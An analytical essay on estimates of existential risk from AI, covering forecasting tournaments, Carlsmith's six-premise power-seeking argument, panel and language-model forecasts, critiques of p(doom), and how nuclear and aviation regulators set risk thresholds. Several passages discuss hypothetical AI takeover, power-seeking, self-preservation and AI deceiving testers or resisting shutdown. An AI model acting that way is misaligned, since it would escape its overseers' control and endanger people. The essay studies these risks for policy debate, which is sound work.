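In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of an AI achieving a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's early questions, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. But participants who did better on those questions didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so the scores couldn't show which group to believe about extinction.

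Todd found a similar pattern in newer forecasts of AI progress for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. This record weakens the argument that dangerous AI is too far off to matter this century. It has less bearing on whether very capable AI, once it exists, would kill or disempower people.

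Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates either. A comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team of accomplished forecasters, who put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six steps

People can answer a survey without explaining how they arrived at their number. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out his reasoning in a report first made public in April 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered only the danger that AI systems would seek power over people in ways nobody intended. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make and carry out plans and understand how their actions would affect who is in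 control. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
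| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is valid here even if the premises are related, because each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

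The result depends most on the premises with the lowest probabilities. Raising premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, to 6.4%, whereas raising premise 2 from 80% to 90% only brings it to 5.8%. Changes in the same direction compound, so adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether premise 3 deserves 40% or 50%, so the calculation can't really distinguish a 12% risk from a 1.8% risk. The estimate can also change over time. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures, gets 9.9%.

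Multiplying many steps can also bias the answer downward. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the beginning, and people find it hard to raise their later probabilities enough to reflect that. They are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, which makes a large difference over many steps. Six steps at 80% multiply to 26%, while six at 95% multiply to 74%. A chain of steps also covers only one route to the outcome. Carlsmith's 5% didn't include the other ways he acknowledged AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

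The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a different set of claims, including a separate one that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. A cautious person who gives every claim 80% will get a lower probability of doom from a longer list, although the danger is the same. A longer list can just as easily raise the estimate. If you list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and give each 80%, the probability of doom is 74%.

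These objections are strong reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement. The list is still useful to two people who disagree, because they can compare their figures for each premise and see whether they disagree about engineering, commercial incentives or the chances of stopping an AI that has already caused damage.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly sends new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people) within five years. The panellists answered it for a scenario of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human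 workers, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI models. For its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the institute has four leading models each search the web and read sources, then reports the median of their forecasts. It repeats the exercise weekly. The table below uses the 10 September forecasts from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

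| Median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models (AIRO) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts considered a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 five times as probable if progress was rapid. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. AI has progressed faster than most panellists expected, so by their own answers they have a reason to move from the slow-progress figures towards the rapid ones.

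That doesn't mean slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, because the two possible worlds that a conditional forecast compares may differ in other ways too. In a world with rapid progress, for example, governments may also be racing each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this gap between conditional and causal questions as a known flaw in the method.

LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, for which forecasts could be checked. The median probability given to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Unlike in the tournament, the superforecasters gave a higher figure than the experts. AIRO also includes smaller losses, and Harford thinks that these might reveal something about larger ones. Forecasts of smaller losses can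 show whether a forecaster understands how AI fails in practice. But someone could be very good at predicting accidents that kill 50 people without knowing how often such accidents grow into one that kills 800 million.

"Catastrophe" can also refer to a smaller event. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts judged 24 categories of AI risk. On current trends, they thought 18 of the categories were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, which the researchers defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. The researchers warned against adding up the probabilities, because the categories overlap. Their financial threshold matches the one LEAP used for its smaller event, so the headline "10%"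 and LEAP's 2% by 2050 refer to very different disasters.

### AI models as forecasters

AIRO's use of AI models had some justification. In July 2026, a model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasts about upcoming events. But ForecastBench can only score questions that resolve fairly soon, while AIRO's figures for 2050 and 2100 concern unprecedented events. Conditional questions may be another weakness. The AIRO models' forecast for 2030 was 1.42 times as high under the assumption of faster progress over the next six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

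The four models didn't agree very closely either. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Later that month, Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%, presumably because a weekly update had changed it, although the danger itself hadn't obviously changed in the meantime.

A larger experiment followed in November. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at every level of reasoning it offered. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The corresponding range for the 1,321 human researchers in 2023 was 0% to 70%.

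More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at $16 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of their stated uncertainty ranges. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

Kauk doesn't treat this as 241 separate opinions. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the 2023 survey, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train models in similar ways to give acceptable answers. The models may be repeating an average of what people have written, and their similar numbers may create the impression of a consensus that human experts don't have.

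### What agreement and disagreement show about accuracy

Averaging many estimates improves accuracy only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If 241 forecasters make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about 6% of one forecaster's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 71%, and adding more forecasters hardly helps. Language models' errors could well be more correlated than that. Human researchers' errors are correlated too, because they read the same arguments and, like Hinton, take each other's estimates into account.

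Wide disagreement is more informative because it limits how many people can be close to the truth. If one researcher says 0.1% and another says 50%, at least one has badly misjudged the evidence, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to investigate the reasons for the disagreement. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that might become uncontrollable, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should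 be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The least worried respondents were the least familiar with research on AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that clearer teaching of such concepts would help. Ignorance of the arguments may explain some of the scepticism, but people who find an argument implausible also have little reason to study it. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and 9% of those were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated. That is too few for firm conclusions about what safety researchers believe.

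The mathematical results of 2026 have made one difference between the clusters easier to judge. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and that position is now much harder to defend. It is still disputed whether people could always switch off such a system.

The essay in AI as Normal Technology rejects forecasts of human extinction from AI as a basis for policy. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. One of Hanania's readers replied that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. That is a good answer to anyone whose estimate falls between those two figures,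 but it won't persuade the researchers who put the risk close to zero.

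## Can a personal estimate be justified to someone who does not share it?

Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing their most capable models for anyone to copy and run, on the grounds that experts put the chance of extinction at 10%. A company that would lose business can fairly ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a good answer. They reissued the essay in October 2026, the month after Hubinger's post, because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

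They argue that estimates of extinction from AI lack the support a government needs before it acts on them. They don't object to forecasting in general, or in principle to giving a unique event a probability, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In their view, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, by deriving the number from a trusted model, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

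### Past frequencies

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Tetlock's example is Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. A forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and these happen at different rates.

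People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons for estimating the risk of extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or to lose control of one. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused doesn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few for a reliable trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people fear.

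Every forecast involves choosing a reference class, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI differs from car insurance only in degree. Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, makes this point in defense of forecasters in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, using the example of nuclear war. The analyst James Acton compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons to predicting the 2024 American election from only the elections before 1804. He still thought such forecasts were worth attempting, because the attempt makes people ask which events would raise or lower the odds.

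Hickman is right that officials can't wait for a good reference class before they think about a danger. But the exercise Acton recommends mainly produces a list of things to watch for. That list is useful whether your initial estimate is 1% or 20%, so it gives a sceptic no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

### Models

Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, even though nobody has seen it happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as size increases, and they can extend that relationship to larger ones. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

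Forecasters have no comparable model of AI. Some have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by guessing how much the brain does, but these estimates don't address whether people could control such an AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of doom into four components. It reports no known expert estimates for any of them, so it uses "rough numerical guesses" and makes no predictions. Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises were also judgements.

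A LessWrong post from February 2026, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that more evidence wouldn't bring people's estimates together. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes your odds only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough and someone who thinks it never will both expect no such disaster before then. If one starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favor of doom and the other at 99 to 1 against, another year without a disaster changes neither's odds. Some evidence could even push their estimates further apart. When a new model finds many unknown software flaws, one person may see AI's abilities growing faster than our control over them, and the other may see a warning that will bring regulation in time.

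This argument is convincing about the absence of disaster, but it goes too far if applied to all evidence. A theory of why AI would turn on people usually implies something about the systems we already have, such as whether they deceive their testers or resist being switched off. If a rival theory implies the opposite, experiments can favour one over the other. Such experiments haven't settled much so far, and the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worriers hardly narrowed their disagreement.

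### Judgement and track records

Without frequencies or a model, a forecaster has only judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read participants' written reasons from the 2022 persuasion tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. Participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from nearly zero to 1%.

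A forecaster who can't explain a number may still have a good record. In December 2021 Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. As Hickman recounts, their combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Hickman suggests judging views on AI by people's records too, and giving less weight to those who call AI hype if its progress keeps surprising them.

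Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. A good record of predicting AI progress is more relevant to estimating the risk of extinction, but mainly to estimating when very capable AI will arrive.

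Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument that track records can't identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. In their example, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under squared-error scoring. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would have to make about a hundred million.

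Those numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events should expect about five of them to happen, but if the true probability of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. But we don't have 500 questions that resemble human extinction and whose answers we already know. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes therefore still stands, and it is the better one.

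Some critics suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who go into AI research tend to believe that AI can change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, where worry about extinction is common. Those are fair reasons for suspicion, but the critics' third reason is weaker. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the upper end of a range. But suppose you consider 0.01%, 1% and 10% equally plausible. You get the best expected score by stating their average, 3.7%, even though the middle value is 1%. You should also be willing to bet at 3.7%, so stating it isn't exaggeration.

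### What a government has to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't restrict people because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". People can ignore published odds for a horse race, but a company has to obey the law, so the government owes it an explanation, especially if the law burdens some people much more than others. This explanation is more important because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost any restriction, even if the 1% is a guess.

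One reply is that an official who refuses to state a probability still relies on one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and halve the probability of a disaster that would cause $100 trillion in losses. That is roughly a year of the world's output, and far too low a figure for human extinction. The rule's expected benefit is half the probability of the disaster times $100 trillion, which exceeds the rule's cost if the probability is above 0.2%. An official who weighs expected costs and benefits and rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were lower than that.

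Hickman finds the same thing in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but not by how much, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates without specifying the range. They also mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, so they seem to have a figure near 0.015% in mind.

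So the official can't avoid the question, but that doesn't make anyone's answer right. The calculation gives 0.2% as the probability at which the rule starts to be worth its cost. It provides no evidence about whether the real probability is above or below that, so a company that asked for a justification of the 10% estimate would still not have one.

The principle also creates a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the belief that AI poses no serious danger is controversial too, and people whom AI might kill can reasonably reject it. Aryeh Englander, who studied these estimates as a graduate student, commented under their essay that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the risk is low, and that a policy should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. The cognitive scientist Marcus, who doubts that humans will go extinct any time soon, similarly notes in *p(doom)* that we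 take precautions with synthetic biology even though nobody can estimate the chance that it will kill us all.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government can't justify a restriction by citing a percentage. It would have to cite the reasons behind the percentage, such as what AI systems have done in tests or how earlier safeguards failed, and people could then dispute those reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that the reasons will always be too weak to justify a restriction.

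### Objections from people who fear AI

Many people who take the danger seriously don't like p(doom) either. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King complains that people who use the term with different periods or conditions in mind can argue about different things without noticing. A disagreement about the next ten years could be about whether language models can lead to general intelligence, whereas a disagreement about what follows superintelligence is more likely to be about how hard superintelligence is to align.

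In the comments, Vladimir Nesov shows how two people who use the word "doom" differently can miss what they agree on. Alice says 90%, meaning that AI will probably take control of the future from humanity, though she doesn't expect it to kill everyone. Bob says 5%, meaning extinction. He also thinks humanity will almost certainly lose control, but accepts that in exchange for having AI. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to keep control. They expect much the same future but disagree about whether it is acceptable, and they never discuss that disagreement. In the same thread, Christiano advised naming the outcome, such as extinction or an AI takeover.

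*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the bookkeeping. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation and E a permanent loss of humanity's future. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The last term covers the possibility that people could lose control gradually, through changes in institutions, without a catastrophe. If someone gives C a probability of 10%, thinks a fifth of such catastrophes would be permanent, and puts gradual loss at 3%, their figure for E is 5%. They could truthfully answer "10%" or "5%" when asked for their p(doom).

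Permanent loss is also hard to define, whereas extinction is a definite event. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether permanent loss should mean a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, and what sort of probabilities the second definition would need. Nobody can confirm at any particular date that humanity will never recover, as the February LessWrong post observes.

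In his thread, which a LessWrong user reposted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky also argues that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI would cause a disaster. He says most people haven't had the practice in calibration that would make their number meaningful, and that forcing an intuition into a percentage may distort it. He also thinks the number works socially like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the facts without pressure. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because he wasn't confident in his answer and thought that the habit of asking for quick numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

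Yudkowsky's first objection was that a useful probability of doom has to be conditional on what people do. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, considers the danger significant but won't give a number, partly because he kept hearing people at AI companies use theirs as if their own choices couldn't change the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained that you can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them, but you can't leave human action out of an estimate for AI, because AI wouldn't exist without it. Leaving out only the precautions is hard too, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them.

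The usual defence is that you can sensibly forecast something you influence, and that hardly anyone has much influence on whether AI causes extinction. If your best and worst efforts would change the probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, your p(doom) is practically the same either way. That's a good answer for most people on LessWrong but a poor one for the chief executive of an AI company, who has more influence and whose estimate is much more likely to be in the newspapers. When Amodei says 25%, we need to know what he is assuming Anthropic will do.

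Commenters on Yudkowsky's thread also defended numbers. One thought numbers obviously added clarity, since you can check several against each other, and wanted a longer argument for why they would make thinking harder. The user who reposted the thread preferred a range such as "between X and Y%" to a word like "unlikely", which people understand in different ways. Yudkowsky's own question about what minimum policy would prevent extinction is also unclear. Commenters asked whose policy he meant and how far the probability had to fall before extinction counted as prevented. One compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years.

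Perhaps the best defence of a personal estimate is that it gets people talking. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking employees of AI companies for their number and then asking why. Someone who says 80% already agrees about the danger, so you can discuss what to do about it, while someone who says less than 1% needs a different conversation. This seems right, but the post, whose author's own figure is around 80%, also assumes that anyone below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". That treats the number like an astrological sign, as a guide to what the person is like, and it would be a bad way to approach a sceptic who has read the arguments and found them weak.

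Harford wonders whether swapping these numbers helps people begin a serious discussion of AI or lets them put it off. He tells of planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but it didn't help because they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. An accurate p(doom) could be just as unhelpful to a government that didn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or for software that nobody can switch off.

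### Starting from the decision

Englander answers much of this by beginning with the decision. In *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, which he first wrote as a comment on Marcus's article, he first asks at which probabilities you would change what you do. You then collect estimates from experts and models and see what range they cover. If every plausible estimate falls between 10% and 90%, and you would act the same way anywhere in that range, you can stop. Otherwise you consider whether a better estimate is worth the time and money. If it is, you divide the problem into smaller questions, put each to people who know the subject, and keep going only where an answer could still change the decision.

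A wide range of estimates can therefore be enough to decide on a measure. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* makes the strong claim that any figure above 1% is enough for institutions to tell which measures would help and which would do harm. The $100 billion safety rule was worth its cost if the probability of extinction was above 0.2%, and at least three-quarters of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a higher probability than that. They could have supported the rule without settling whether the risk was 0.25% or 12%. The superforecasters' estimates fell on both sides of 0.2%, so the exact number would have mattered for them.

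The result also depends on the rule halving the risk. If the rule removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth its cost only for a p(doom) above 10%. If it increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no p(doom) would justify it. Anyone weighing the rule therefore needs two probabilities of doom, one with the rule and one without, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by making doom conditional on action.

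Englander admits that choosing the cut-off is "a much more difficult question" than describing the procedure, and that he was still working through the literature on it. Someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum which decisions depend on p(doom), and how sensitive they are to its exact value, but did not know of any concrete examples (*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*). A person deciding what to work on can pick a cut-off that suits their own values, but a regulator has to pick one for millions of people who disagree about how much safety is worth.

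## How do nuclear power and aviation decide how much risk is acceptable?

American nuclear regulators had to pick such a cut-off after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in March 1979, and it took them until 1986. People usually trace the long debate about how safe is safe enough to a 1969 paper in *Science* by the engineer Chauncey Starr.

Starr inferred how much risk people accept from their behaviour. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity, and compared them with the benefits in dollars. For the same benefit, people accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit raised the accepted risk about eightfold.

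This method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not have known about a risk or been able to avoid it. When asked directly in a 1978 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people generally thought that the risks of many familiar technologies were too high. Regulators kept Starr's idea of comparing a new risk with existing ones, but had to decide which existing risks to use and how far below them to set the limit.

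### The American safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how officials first relied on pessimistic assumptions about accidents and on several layers of protection, without anyone calculating the risk that remained.

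A 1975 government study of reactor safety provided a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and work out which safety systems would have to fail for it to get worse. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence damages the reactor core once in 100,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences to get a total for the plant.

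The NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts proposed a trial set of goals in 1980. Most had two numbers, an upper limit and a lower target. The committee based some of them on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. The committee therefore set a limit of ten delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a target of fewer than two. Owners of plants that met the goals would still have to make improvements that cost less than $1 million per cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented.

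The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years. The final policy of August 1986 states that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numbers indicate whether plants achieve this:

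- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Guidance for newer reactor designs converts these percentages into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. The NRC chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern about the plant. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The background risks come from mortality statistics, but the 0.1% is a judgement about what people ought to find negligible.

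Nobody could detect such a small increase in cancer by counting cases, so the NRC's staff needed limits on things that engineers could analyse more directly. They decided that core damage should happen less than once per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). An industry group had proposed that figure in 1981, so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all American reactors. The staff also wanted the containment building to fail in no more than one in ten core-damage accidents. Together, these limits allow no more than one release per 100,000 reactor-years. The staff later worked backwards from the goal for prompt deaths and adopted the same figure for a large early release, one that escapes before people nearby can leave.

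The 1986 policy had also suggested a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for a "large release" of radioactive material, without defining "large". The staff spent years trying to define it. They gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve.

The core-damage figure, the best-known number in nuclear safety, is mainly a check on the NRC's own rules. The NRC has never made it a general licensing requirement, although Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* describes it as a level that American operators must show they meet. In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants did better than the health goals, but they thought the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They wanted staff to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a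 whole were strict enough, while each plant had to comply with the regulations.

That may be changing for new reactors. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes an optional licensing route, approved in March 2026, that gives risk assessment a much larger role. Applicants propose their own targets and overall measures of risk.

### Two British limits and the space between them

According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators consider a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

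The Health and Safety Executive published this scheme in 1988, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor had called for an open discussion of tolerable risk. The upper limit was close to a British person's yearly chance of dying in a road accident at the time. Starr had proposed the same limit for American reactors in 1981, because he thought people normally accepted that much risk in everyday life.

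The idea of reasonable practicability is older than nuclear power. In 1949 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a miner killed by the collapse of an underground roadway that his employer had left unsupported. The court held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

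Suppose that each of 1,000 people living near a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it. Over 40 years, that comes to 0.4 expected deaths. Equipment that halves the risk would prevent 0.2 expected deaths, which is worth £400,000 if the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The operator would have to install the equipment if it cost £400,000, and probably also if it cost £800,000, since twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. It could refuse if the cost were £40 million. The law sets no exact ratio of cost to benefit, so operators and inspectors have to settle the cases in between.

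ALARP gives a company a reason to keep improving after it has met the upper limit. The exact position of that limit also matters less, because the company must take cheap precautions anyway. But ALARP can be expensive, and it leaves a lot to inspectors' judgement. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), which the prime minister commissioned, blames regulation for much of the high cost of British nuclear projects. It recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. It also proposes replacing the test of gross disproportion with one of ordinary proportionality. The law firm Burges Salmon says in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* that the proposed wording is substantively identical to a test it had submitted.

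The government promised to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that an outside assessment found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including one on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late. Britain adopted its two numbers nearly forty years ago, and officials are still debating how to treat risks that fall between them.

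The United States is having a similar argument about radiation. Employers must obey fixed dose limits and keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed keeping the limits but dropping the second requirement. The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman, who objected that the change would expose workers and the public to more radiation to save the industry money. The NRC's chairman replied that the new rule would be clearer and no less safe.

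The NRC also considered relying entirely on pass-or-fail dose limits. It decided against this because the evidence doesn't support the idea that radiation is harmless below some dose, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). If every dose carries some risk, a company that stays just under the limit may still be causing deaths that it could cheaply prevent, which is a good reason to want something besides a limit.

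### One in a billion flight-hours

Aviation regulators derived their limit from the accident record. When they developed it, large airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well, so they allowed all the systems on an aircraft together one such accident per 10 million hours. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, they then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance equally among them:

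(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour.

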